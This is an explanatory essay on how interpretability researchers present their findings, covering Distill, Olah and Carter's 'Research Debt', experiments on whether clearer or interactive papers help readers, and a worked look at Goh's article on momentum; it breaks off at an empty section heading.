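# Explanatory writing and visualization in interpretability research

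## What interpretability researchers study and how they publish it

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Engineers set up a very large collection of adjustable numbers and run a training procedure that changes them little by little until the outputs are good. They do not write the program's rules themselves. The result often works very well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it gave one answer and not another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, remarked in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this tends to alarm people outside the field when they first hear it.

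One influential group of interpretability researchers treats explaining a finding as part of the research. Its members invent notation, design diagrams (many interactive) and write at length for readers outside their teams. Much of their early work appeared in Distill, an online journal with volumes from 2016 to 2021. Since 2021 their main outlet has been Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website where the company's interpretability team publishes its articles. In what follows, "exposition" means the prose, notation, examples, diagrams and interactive figures that make an article's finding understandable.

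### Units, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of small computing elements, called neurons or units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which training adjusts, and adds up the results. In many networks, it then outputs the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. That output is the unit's activation.

Suppose a unit in an image network takes input from three earlier units, which respond to wheels, windows and fur. Its weights are 0.8 for wheels, 0.5 for windows and −1 for fur. A photograph of a parked car produces activations of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.6, and the unit outputs 1.6. A photograph of a dog at a window produces 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 0 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the unit outputs zero. The unit works as a crude car detector. These numbers are invented, and a real unit usually has far more inputs.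 But in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit much like this one in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature, but in general a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activations of many units. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation. The wheel, window, fur and car units above form a very small circuit.

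Not every unit corresponds to a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe another unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot examine separately. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

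In language models, a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model handles as one item. Current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a list of numbers, pass the lists through many layers and end with a prediction of the next token. Some layers move information from one token's position to another's, and others work on each position separately. The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each position. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it, so early layers can affect later ones only through the stream. Language models also contain circuits. Amodei gives the example of a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

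### Choosing what to show and how to draw it

Interpretability researchers start from what Amodei calls "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Unlike a heart in an anatomical drawing, these have no natural appearance for readers to recognize, and mostly no names, so researchers have to decide which numbers to show and how to draw them.

The first decision is hard because the tools for finding features find so many. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large set. By 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. The autoencoder also processes each token separately. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or other things that matter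 little to someone checking a model's behavior.

In the same update, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe an attempt to shorten the list. They averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 (the right answer is 88). The most active token-by-token features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the averaged version brought up features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what a reader would want to know. The researchers then had a language model judge both kinds of list. Token-by-token lists scored 95% on a test of identifying the right turn among ten, and averaged lists scored 74%. But the judge chose the averaged list as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Because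 the judge was a model, the experiment does not show which list a human reader would understand more easily.

Researchers sometimes have to invent names for what they find in a model. Some units in InceptionV1 respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which probably helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The idea is simple in hindsight, but the units puzzled Olah and colleagues at first. English had no word for them, so the researchers coined "high-low frequency detector". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this problem is general. Because humans and machines have different concepts, they say, the field needs new words that are precise enough to inform and general enough to reuse. They demonstrate one new word that controls the length of a model's answers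 and another that makes the answers more varied. Length and variety are already familiar ideas, so the demonstrations support the case for steering models with new words better than the case for learning unfamiliar concepts from models.

Interpretability researchers could not rely on settled conventions when they wrote. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods or how to evaluate results. A chemist can print a structural formula without explaining how to read it, but the author of an interpretability article often has to invent a diagram and teach readers to use it on the same page. Readers who have only just learned to read a diagram will find it hard to notice what it leaves out.

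### Where findings appear

Machine learning researchers usually publish their work as conference papers, which are PDFs of limited length that reviewers judge before publication. Researchers get academic credit and some outside scrutiny this way, but the papers cannot include animated or interactive figures. Carter and Olah (2017) complained about this limitation when they announced their journal, *Distill*. Their other complaint concerned careers, because explanatory work without a venue did not count as a real academic contribution.

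Many interpretability findings now appear as web articles that a company or research group publishes on its own site. Authors choose the length, the kinds of figures, and how much review the work gets before publication. Articles on the same site can vary considerably in how finished they are. Anthropic asks readers to treat its periodic updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and so to give them much less weight than a full paper.

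Self-published articles often receive public scrutiny after they appear. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, another company that studies the inside of models, applied Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to a simple mechanism that was already known. Forum posts offer quicker, less formal scrutiny. When Anthropic published a long article on "global workspace" representations in July 2026, the forum post *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepted that the technique had found something significant but questioned how much it showed about consciousness. Hugging Face's illustrated explainer *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an openly available model.

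Researchers publish some results as interactive tools with little or no written argument. An early example was Andrej Karpathy's demonstration that let people watch a small network train in their web browser. Interactive articles combine the tool with the argument. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen defines them as narrative text joined to interactive graphics and computational simulations. Conlen also says they are difficult and costly to produce, which partly explains why they remain uncommon.

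### Origins

The idea that readers should be able to operate a text owes much to the interface designer Bret Victor. His essay *Explorable Explanations* (2011) analyzes a California ballot proposal to add $18 to the annual car registration bill and spend the money on state parks. The analysis is an ordinary paragraph, except that readers can adjust some of the numbers. When a reader drags the $18 fee to another figure, the text changes to show how much money the state would collect and whether the parks could stay open. In a second example, about an electronic filter, readers can move the controls and discover that the textbook formula for one of the filter's frequencies is only an approximation.

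Victor wanted readers to use these controls to check the author's argument. In a 2024 postscript he recommended Distill's articles but complained that "explorable explanation" had come to mean any article with interactive pictures. Nearly all of these articles were written to teach, whereas he had meant an argument whose assumptions and calculations the reader can see, change and use to rebut the author. The difference matters in interpretability because a figure that lets readers browse examples selected by the author may help them understand a claim without letting them test it.

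Much of the craft of explanatory visualization in interpretability research came from newspaper graphics desks. Shan Carter, later a founding editor of Distill, did much of the development work on the New York Times electoral map of 2012, according to chartsnthings' *Shan Carter (and an army of others) share some sketches* (2012). For the same election, Carter and Mike Bostock built a diagram of the ways either candidate could win. Nine contested states with two possible results each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many to list usefully. The two settled early on a branching tree, and Carter then thought of ending each branch once one candidate had enough votes. In OpenNews' *The NYT’s Visual Election Outcome Explorer*, Bostock describes sketching competing versions, annotating nearly everything, and asking whether the most noticeable thing in a graphic is the insight or an accident of the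 layout. An interpretability researcher with a million feature activations faces much the same problem, but can't rely on readers knowing what the features are, as newspaper readers know what states and votes are.

Carter moved to Google and then OpenAI, and co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing. Martin Wattenberg also came from journalism, making early interactive pieces at the financial site SmartMoney before working on machine learning at Google, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Martin Wattenberg*.

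The third source was the personal blog of Chris Olah, who later studied the inside of neural networks at Google and OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), Olah began with networks so small that a picture can show everything they do. One example has two classes of points on a flat surface, a disc and a ring around it, which the network must separate with a straight line at its last step. A layer of two units, of the type Olah considers, can stretch and bend the surface but cannot cut it, so the disc stays surrounded however many such layers the network has. A layer can also collapse the surface onto a line, but then points from the two classes land on top of each other. An animation shows a network getting stuck at 80% accuracy on this task. Adding a third unit gives the network a third dimension to work in, which makes the problem easy. The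 post includes a short proof that two units per layer are not enough, and the pictures show why.

By 2017, Olah's posts averaged over 100,000 readers each, according to *Research Debt* (2017). The topology post was still inspiring other writing in 2025, including *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*. In a comment on that piece, Olah wrote of the topological approach, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He had found it more useful to think in terms of circuits and of features as directions.

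### Three questions and eight cases

The topology post was clear and its proof was sound, and its author still found the approach to be of limited use for understanding real networks. Clarity, correctness and usefulness can come apart, so each case of exposition raises three separate questions. Did readers understand the finding? Did it deserve the trust they placed in it? Did other researchers build on it? Eight cases, in order of date, give material for answers:

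- 2016 to 2021: Distill publishes articles on machine learning and has reviewers assess the quality of the explanation.
- March 2017: Olah and Carter publish the essay *Research Debt*, on the explaining and tidying of ideas that a field leaves undone.
- 2017 onward: *Feature Visualization*, one of the five articles in that year's volume in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*, and later work use computed images and lists of examples to show what a unit responds to.
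- March 2020 to 2021: the Circuits articles, from *Zoom In* to *Curve Circuits* (2021) and others, present diagrams of a network's weights as evidence of how it works.
- 2021 onward: the first Transformer Circuits papers introduce new notation and very small "toy" models.
- March 2025: Anthropic publishes attribution graphs, which show the features that influenced one another, and the output, on a single prompt.
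- April 2025: Anthropic's team posts advice on starting out in interpretability, part of a wider body of guidance that shapes how newcomers write.
- July 2026: Anthropic publishes *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which borrows an analogy from the science of consciousness.

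## The "Research Debt" essay and experiments on whether clearer papers help

Programmers take on "technical debt" when they use a shortcut that gets software finished sooner but makes it harder to maintain. Olah and Carter applied the idea to science in *Research Debt*, which Olah mostly wrote and Carter illustrated. Researchers take on this debt when they move on to their next result without explaining and tidying the last one. The essay also served as the argument for having Distill.

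Olah and Carter compare a field such as mathematics to a mountain. Each generation lays new stones on the summit, and every newcomer has to climb to the top before adding one. People in the field expect the climb to be hard and treat it as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter think much of the difficulty is avoidable and exists because nobody has written really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks.

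### Four kinds of debt

The essay lists four kinds of debt. The most familiar is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and everyone who needs it has to struggle. Another is undigested ideas, for which nobody has yet found the analogies and terms that would make them simple. A third is bad notation, which survives because a field tends to keep whatever its pioneers first wrote down. One of Olah and Carter's examples is π. A full turn is 2π radians, so a quarter turn is π/2, an eighth is π/4, and students have to keep halving in their heads. If the symbol stood for a full turn, a quarter turn would be a quarter of the symbol.

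The last kind is noise, which Olah and Carter think is the main way experts experience research debt. An expert often wants only a one-sentence summary of a new paper but has to struggle through the paper to get it. Authors seek everyone's attention because that is the easiest way to reach the few people who would care, and universities reward them for writing a lot.

*Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020) reprints the list outside Distill, on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The page also serves as a tag for posts that explain difficult work.

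### The cost of a bad explanation

The central argument is about who does the work of getting an idea across, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labor. An author can put a lot of effort into an explanation to make it easy for readers, or put in very little and leave readers to work it out. If the author spends *a* hours explaining and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours understanding, the total time is *a* + *bN* hours, and only the readers' part grows with *N*.

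Olah and Carter say that if Olah saved one second for each of the 100,000 people who read a typical post of his, he would save humanity 30 hours (27.8, to be exact). With an audience of that size, a long afternoon spent improving one confusing diagram could easily save readers more time than it took.

Most research papers have far smaller audiences. Suppose an author spends 80 extra hours, or two working weeks, making an article clearer. This saves time overall if readers together save more than 80 hours. With 300 readers, each has to save 16 minutes, which seems quite achievable for a difficult paper, but with 20 readers, each has to save four hours.

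Olah and Carter also apply the formula to a whole field, in which N researchers are trying to follow one another's work. Each writes one explanation and reads N − 1, which takes a + b(N − 1) hours. This total grows with the field, even though the time spent writing stays the same. At some size nobody has enough time, so researchers specialize in narrower areas with fewer people to follow, and the field fragments.

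Suppose each researcher has 1,000 hours a year for writing and reading, spends 100 of them writing, and needs 10 hours to understand each colleague's work. That leaves time for the work of 90 colleagues. If everyone wrote for 200 hours instead, and this halved the reading time to 5 hours, each researcher would have time for 160. But if halving the reading time took 600 hours of writing, each would have time for only 80, and the field would be worse off than before.

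So a lot depends on how many hours of reading an extra hour of writing saves, and the essay has no data on this. The model is a way of thinking about the problem, not evidence that most papers need more work. It also treats the audience as fixed. A clearer article may attract people who would otherwise have given up early, and the formula counts their added reading time as a drawback, though reaching them is probably the best thing the article achieved.

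Incentives are also a problem, because the author spends the time a, while other people save time on b. An author who cares only about the next publication has no reason to spend the 80 hours, however much time it would save in total.

### Explaining an idea can change it

In Olah and Carter's account, research debt includes a failure to digest ideas, as well as poor writing. Some researchers privately understand an idea much better than anything in print suggests, but haven't shared that understanding. Olah and Carter argue that explaining an idea well often means replacing it with a better version, rather than adding "a layer of polish" at the end. Finding that version can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

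Complex numbers are a good illustration, and the essay's references include a textbook on them, Needham's *Visual Complex Analysis*. The usual definition introduces a number i whose square is −1, and gives a rule that multiplying a + bi by i produces −b + ai. Even if an editor stated the rule more clearly, it would still look arbitrary. But if the reader draws a + bi as a point on a flat surface, a steps across and b steps up, then multiplying by i turns the point a quarter of the way around the origin. Multiplying 1 by i twice turns it halfway around, to −1, so the reader can see why i squared is −1 and can guess what multiplying by i three times will do.

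Olah and Carter also claim that researchers use notation and diagrams to think as well as to explain, so someone who cannot explain an idea well often does not understand it as well as they could. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though someone who explains an idea well may not fully understand it either.

If explaining ideas means transforming them, that also limits who can do it. One textbook author would be spread too thin to rework every idea in a field, and less expert writers would lack the deep understanding the work requires.

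### Why so few researchers do this work

Olah and Carter wrote in 2017 that almost nobody was working as a research "distiller". They considered a cynical explanation that authors benefit from obscurity, because difficult writing can make work look impressive, hide that it is dull or impossible to reproduce, and slow down competitors. They accepted that such incentives exist but had not found that these motivated most good researchers. They also doubted that researchers dislike explaining things, since they knew many who wanted to do it.

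Their own answer was that distillers lack support. There was no career path, nowhere to learn the skills and few role models. They traced these problems to the low academic standing of explanatory work, which they also complained about when they announced Distill. Olah had benefited from informal support but thought it too unreliable for anyone to build a career on. They proposed Distill as one part of the remedy and said that someone would also have to provide training and steady jobs.

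Lucy Keer, who had left physics after finishing a thesis, recognized the description. In Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled*, a 2017 response, Keer describes distillers as people who return to the same material repeatedly because they want to understand it, and who soon disappear from institutions that reward only the fastest route to the top. Keer goes a little further than Olah and Carter, and thinks that revisiting old material can itself lead to original research. This is one person's experience, and most of the evidence in Olah and Carter's essay is also personal experience.

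### An experiment on editing economics papers

Economists have tested part of the argument. For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers by 22 doctoral students in New Zealand and had two professional editors revise each one. Together the editors spent about six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. They were not economists and had instructions not to change the content, so they were unlikely to have improved the economics. The students then checked that the edited versions kept their meaning.

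Eighteen writing professionals and 30 academic economists each judged ten papers, five original and five edited. No judge saw both versions of the same paper or knew that any had been edited. The writing professionals rated the edited papers 1.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.6 standard deviations.

The economists, who judged the papers as research, also preferred the edited versions, rating them about 0.4 points (0.2 standard deviations) higher. They said they were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, up from about 59%, and they put its chance of getting into a good journal 4.1 points higher, up from about 33%. They also seemed less likely to reject the edited papers without review, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

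This complicates the essay's account of incentives. Six hours of editing is a small effort, and the paper's author gets the benefit, so a self-interested researcher has a reason to make a paper at least this much clearer. But the editors did the kind of polishing that Olah and Carter distinguish from distillation. The experiment did not test whether an author benefits from spending months finding a better version of an idea.

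The gains were larger for papers that had started out badly written. Their chance of conference acceptance rose by 11.1 points, compared with 5.8 for the better-written half, and only the gain for the badly written papers was statistically significant. But Feld and colleagues also tested whether the two gains differed from each other, and the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.35). The data therefore don't establish that editing helps only bad writers, and are compatible with a moderate benefit for everyone.

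Two of the three authors, Lines and Ross, worked for the consultancy that did the editing, and both edited papers in the study. The team registered the design in advance and blinded the judges, which limits how much this involvement could have biased the results. An older experiment found the opposite effect. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong changed the wording of the conclusions of four management papers and found that academics thought less of the clearer versions. Feld and colleagues give more weight to their own experiment because it used 30 whole papers and professional editors, which seems reasonable.

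The more serious limitation is that the experiment did not test the economists on what the papers said. In half of the readings, they spent less than four and a half minutes on the paper, which is realistic for conference screening but far too short to check an argument. The experiment shows that hurried experts think more highly of the same research when it is better written. The original prose may have hidden the papers' merits, or the edited prose may have made them look stronger than they were. Only an independent measure of each paper's quality could distinguish these explanations.

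### Understanding and confidence can come apart

Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues (2021), in *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding*, tested readers' understanding. They rewrote abstracts of real papers on social anxiety, solar cells and populist politics in four styles each, trying to keep the content the same. The hardest style used 230 words and 15 acronyms, with no first-person narrator. The easiest used 110 words and no acronyms, and included a first-person narrator, a time or place, and words that marked the order of ideas.

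They randomly assigned the abstracts to 170 third-year science students, asked how confident the students were that they had understood, and then asked two multiple-choice questions about why the scientists had done the research and what its main message was.

| Style of abstract | Words | Acronyms | Confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 110 | 0 | 62 | 58% |
| Easy | 160 | 3 | 58 | 39% |
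| Hard | 160 | 6 | 55 | 41% |
| Hardest | 230 | 15 | 49 | 48% |

Students answered more questions correctly with the easiest style than with the hardest, and Ryba and colleagues report a significant overall effect (p = 0.027). They modeled understanding as changing steadily with style, but the results in their table do not appear to follow that pattern. Students who read the intermediate "easy" version did worse than those who read the hardest one, yet felt more confident.

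The dip in the middle could be chance, and so could the main difference, between 58% and 48%. If the 628 answers were spread evenly, each percentage is based on about 157 of them, and a gap of eight or ten points is less than two standard errors. The confidence scores are more regular, rising at every step as the text gets easier. When a writer asks colleagues whether a draft is clear, their answers are the same kind of measure as these confidence scores.

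### The case for interactive articles

Making interactive figures takes much more work than six hours of editing. In 2020 Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and two colleagues published a review of sixty interactive articles that describes what the extra work might achieve. A version of the review is a chapter in Conlen's thesis. They describe articles that let readers run a simulation in the browser without installing anything, or open a definition only when they need it. In some New York Times charts, readers draw the trend they expect before they see the data, and experiments by other researchers suggest that this kind of prompt improves recall. Splitting a lesson into small pieces that learners can take at their own pace also tends to help.

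Most of this evidence concerns single techniques, and much of it comes from research on teaching. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little testing of whole interactive articles, and that large publishers won't share their data. They also describe many drawbacks. Making an interactive article is closer to building a website than to writing a blog post, and often takes a team. The code may stop working within a few years, and a researcher's career usually benefits more from another paper. They warn that readers may ignore the interactive parts, which would waste the author's effort. In one of the few public data points, the New York Times said that only a fraction of its readers interact with such features.

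Hohman was more positive in an interview with Storybench, saying that interactive journalism techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". That may be true of some techniques, but the claim is too strong given the review's remarks about thin evidence.

Patel, Kuo and Wenzel directly tested whether simulations help readers learn from a scientific paper in *Do Interactive Simulations in Journal Articles Promote Learning?* Psychology papers usually describe an experimental task in words and still pictures, and people who have never done the task may find it hard to imagine. The researchers gave undergraduates who were new to the subject an article that combined text with images, videos, or simulations of the tasks. Those with simulations did best on a test afterwards. The published abstract doesn't give the number of students or the size of the difference, so the result is encouraging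 but weak evidence. The setting also favored simulations, because using a simulation of a task is almost the same as doing the task.

### What readers do with interactive figures

People reading outside a laboratory can stop whenever they like. In *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*, Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) recorded how visitors used three articles on the open web. Two were about music. The third, by two doctoral students in computer science, explained dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for showing data with many dimensions on a flat page. It is the closest of the three to interpretability articles, because interpretability researchers use these methods too.

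Half of the desktop visits to that article lasted less than two minutes, according to Conlen's thesis. About three quarters of visitors reached the end, where they could click buttons to compare three algorithms. Of those, 41% never clicked, and so missed part of the explanation. The typical visitor did not touch the slider that changed the main picture. Only about 5% alternated between moving the slider and inspecting the artworks it rearranged, as someone would to find out what the slider meant.

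Readers used the interactive features more in the music articles. On the desktop version of an article about rhythm, 85% of visitors played the beats. An article on tuning a guitar included a working guitar, and the typical desktop visitor adjusted its strings 42 times. Only 2% used a more advanced control for the beats heard when two strings are slightly out of tune. Conlen concludes that people use interactive features that are central to an article and mostly ignore those that are extras. This seems a fairer summary than the New York Times remark, which had persuaded many designers to avoid interaction altogether.

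The logs also help estimate N in the model, which should be the number of people who tried to understand the article and can be much smaller than the number who opened it. The dimensionality reduction article had 7,055 visits, 3,170 of them on desktop computers. A quarter of the desktop visits, about 790, lasted longer than six and a half minutes. If those were the serious readers, 80 extra hours of work would save time overall only if each of them saved about six minutes. They may well have saved that much, but it is far more to require than one second from each of 100,000 people.

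Logs of reader behavior don't measure learning. *Either Or* (Poehls, Meuschke and colleagues, 2025) measured both. Its 622 participants either watched a video of about 12 minutes on the uncertainties in climate models or read an article on them with pop-up definitions, figures and four small simulations. The two groups remembered the material equally well, both immediately and a week later. Readers who interacted more with the article did not remember more of it, and the video took less time.

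Most participants came through YouTube, which may have favored the video. The quiz covered specific facts, whereas the simulations were meant to give people a feel for how a model fails, so some of their benefit could have gone unmeasured. The study had no version of the article without the interactive parts, so it could not show whether they helped compared with plain text and pictures. Still, its results are evidence against any general claim that interaction makes people remember more.

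### A recent result that does not hold up

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *!nteractivesPub*, compared an interactive paper with a static one. They built an editor that lets researchers add videos and working demonstrations to a paper without programming. In a test with 16 adults, eight read the interactive version and eight read a PDF with the same text and figures, plus links to the videos and demonstrations. On a five-point scale of perceived comprehension, the interactive group averaged 4.24 (SD 0.50) and the PDF group averaged 3.87 (SD 0.60). The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05).

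The reported numbers do not support that. The difference between the averages is 0.37. To see how much such a difference would vary by chance, one squares each standard deviation, divides by the group size, adds the results and takes the square root:

√(0.50²/8 + 0.60²/8) = √0.076 ≈ 0.28

The test statistic t is the difference divided by this figure, so t = 0.37/0.28 ≈ 1.3. With groups this small, t would have to be about 2.15 to reach p = 0.05. A t of 1.3 gives a p of about 0.2, meaning that if the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five. The paper's effect size (0.63) agrees with its averages and standard deviations, but its reported p-value does not.

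A second result has the same problem. Within the interactive group, people who looked at more kinds of content reported better comprehension. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.40, again with p below 0.05, but with eight people a correlation has to exceed 0.7 for p to fall below 0.05.

Even a significant result would have been weak evidence about understanding. The questionnaire asked people how they felt about scientific writing, such as whether journal articles look like an unfamiliar language, and did not ask about the paper's content. The study also found that the interactive group looked at more of the videos and demonstrations, but the PDF readers had to follow a link to see them, so the difference may only reflect that extra step.

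The same paper reports a test with 16 authors, who found writing less of a strain in the new editor than in a conventional one. Wang and colleagues gave them ready-made demonstrations to insert, so the test left out the part of most interactive articles that takes the most work, making the demonstrations.

### The easiness effect

Psychologists have found that clearer writing can also do harm. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) had laypeople read about scientific claims in articles written either for the general public or for experts. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that after reading the popular version, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own understanding, and were less likely to say that they needed to consult an expert.

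Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. They argue that jargon and detail remind readers that a subject is complicated. When a text is easy to read, readers take that ease as a sign that the subject is simple and that they understand it. Simplified accounts may leave people feeling they have "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand", according to the paper as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

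A team at the University of Cologne found that people who watched simpler video summaries of scientific studies understood the content better, but also considered the summaries more credible and had more confidence in their own ability to evaluate the research. The easiness effect therefore doesn't justify writing badly, but readers of a clear text may well know more and still overestimate how well they can judge whether it is true.

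### Expert readers of interpretability research

None of these experiments used interpretability articles or interpretability researchers. The closest experiments in the field test whether pictures of single units help people predict what a unit responds to. The other evidence comes from studies of economists, students and the public, and some of those findings apply to interpretability better than others.

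The editing result probably transfers best. An interpretability researcher choosing which of the week's new papers to read is in much the same position as Feld's economists, with a few minutes for each and no time to check anything. If noise is the main form of debt for experts, that alone makes a clear title and introduction worth having. But editing raised the economists' opinion of a paper without changing its content, so a good first impression of a well-made interpretability article is weak evidence that its finding is correct.

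It is less clear whether the easiness effect applies to experts, who know more about what can go wrong and have better means of checking. But an expert in machine learning may still be unfamiliar with a newly invented type of diagram. In the supplementary materials for a later experiment, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler describe the effect as established for people with no prior beliefs about a claim. Even specialists can be in that position when an article reports a new kind of feature in a model that only its maker can examine. They may know how transformers work but have no independent idea of whether this one contains the feature.

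Spending 80 hours on making a paper clearer looks more worthwhile for an expert audience than its small size would suggest. A researcher who wants to reproduce a method, or use it on another model, can lose days to one ambiguous definition, so saving 20 such readers four hours each is more plausible than it would be for people just reading an essay. For these researchers, a precise statement of the method and working code could save more time than an attractive animation, so the 80 hours might be better spent on the statement and code.

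None of this work tests Olah and Carter's most ambitious claim, that explaining an idea well can improve the idea itself. Feld's editors deliberately left the ideas unchanged, and the studies of interactive articles mostly compared ways of presenting the same material. A fair experiment would be hard to design, because a reworked idea may prove useful years later, when somebody uses it to find something its authors had not thought of. The evidence has to come from following particular diagrams and notations to see whether other researchers could do more with them than with what they had before.

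## Distill, a journal that reviewed the quality of explanation

Olah and Carter blamed research debt partly on the low academic standing of explanatory work, and Distill was their attempt to raise that standing. The site published its first articles in September 2016. In March 2017 they formally launched it as a machine learning journal, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research.

An author could justify spending months on an interactive article if it counted as a publication. Distill's editors complained in *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* that people who made unusual work often got credit only by also writing a conventional "proxy" paper, which meant extra effort for them and two things for everyone else to read.

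Distill took on the outward features of a journal. Its articles had permanent identifiers, appeared in Google Scholar and went through peer review. The editors rejected work substantially similar to a paper published elsewhere, because they did not want people to see Distill articles as blog posts accompanying the real papers. Otherwise, under Distill's submission guidelines, authors could submit new results, explanations of known results, essays, datasets or tools, at any length. The guidelines included a warning that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

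### The reviewer worksheet

Distill's worksheet for reviewers had eleven questions with a score from 1 to 5.

| Area | What reviewers scored |
|---|---|
| Contribution | Significance, given the article's length |
| Communication | Structure; writing style; style of diagrams and interfaces; impact of diagrams, notation or analogies; readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
| Scientific integrity | Support for the claims; treatment of limitations; ease of replicating or refuting the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty |

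Reviewers for machine learning conferences score presentation in much less detail than Distill's did. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, reviewers give five scores, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*: overall rating, confidence in their own review, soundness, contribution and presentation. The presentation score covers the prose, figures and structure, which accounted for five of Distill's eleven scores. Distill's reviewers also had to state what kind of contribution an article made, and a better explanation of a known result was an acceptable answer.

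The worksheet had separate scores for a diagram's style and its impact, meaning whether it gave readers a new way to think. A plain diagram could therefore score higher on impact than a beautiful one. This is close to Olah and Carter's distinction between polishing an idea and finding a better version of it.

Reviewers also had to consider how easily a layperson would understand the article's limitations. This was a good requirement because easy texts tend to make readers overconfident, so an author who makes a finding accessible to outsiders should make its weaknesses accessible too. But the readability score was only an expert's guess about how well other people would understand the article, and the procedure didn't require anyone to test whether they had.

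### An article on momentum

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) shows what the editors wanted. Its subject is a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, *w*, during training so as to reduce an error, *f*(*w*), which one can picture as the height of a landscape. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

w^(k+1) = w^k − α∇f(w^k)

Here *k* counts the steps, ∇f is the slope and α is the step size. Gradient descent is slow in a long, narrow valley. A step small enough to be safe on the steep sides makes hardly any progress along the floor. Momentum adds a memory, *z*, of earlier slopes:

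z^(k+1) = βz^k + ∇f(w^k)

w^(k+1) = w^k − αz^(k+1)

The number β sets how much of the old *z* carries over to the next step. If β is zero, the method is just gradient descent.

At the top of the article, readers can drag sliders for α and β and watch the path through the landscape change. The usual explanation of momentum compares it to a heavy ball rolling downhill. Goh accepts the comparison but says it leaves a lot out, including that momentum can create its own oscillations. Goh explains these using a bowl-shaped landscape, which is simple enough for exact formulas. The error splits into parts, one for each of the bowl's natural directions. Each direction has a curvature λ (an eigenvalue), and gradient descent multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − αλ at every step.

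One of the figures uses three directions, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The best step size for gradient descent is about 1.98. Each step leaves 98% of the error in the shallowest direction, 80% in the middle one and 98% in the steepest, where gradient descent keeps overshooting the bottom. With the best settings for momentum (α about 3.3 and β about 0.67), Goh's formulas show that each step leaves 82% of the error in all three directions in the long run. At these rates, reducing the slowest-shrinking part of the error to a hundredth takes about 230 steps of gradient descent, or about 23 with momentum.

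In Distill (2018), a review of the journal's first year, the editors report that turning a mental picture into working interactive figures exposed gaps in Goh's thinking, because momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". The three equal figures of 82% are probably an example of this, since over a range of settings momentum shrinks the error at the same rate, √β, whatever the curvature.

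This anecdote gives some support to the claim that explaining an idea can improve it, but it is only one anecdote, told by editors with a journal to promote. The formula does not depend on having a figure, and Goh credits earlier researchers with classifying the ways momentum can behave. So the figure improved the author's understanding, but it is less clear that it added to the field's knowledge.

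According to the acknowledgments, Carter redesigned many of the interactive figures, and Olah edited everything from the article's structure to the alignment of its equations. An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors, and a reader found another in an equation.

The article still contains a few small errors. Goh rewrites momentum as a single sum over all past slopes, but the formula adds the sum instead of subtracting it, so with β set to zero it describes gradient descent going uphill. A footnote also gives a convergence rate of 2√β where the correct value is √β. Both errors remained in the article despite two reviewers, two editors and a large readership, though a few lines of algebra are enough to find them. Neither affects the article's conclusions.

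### Public review and runnable figures

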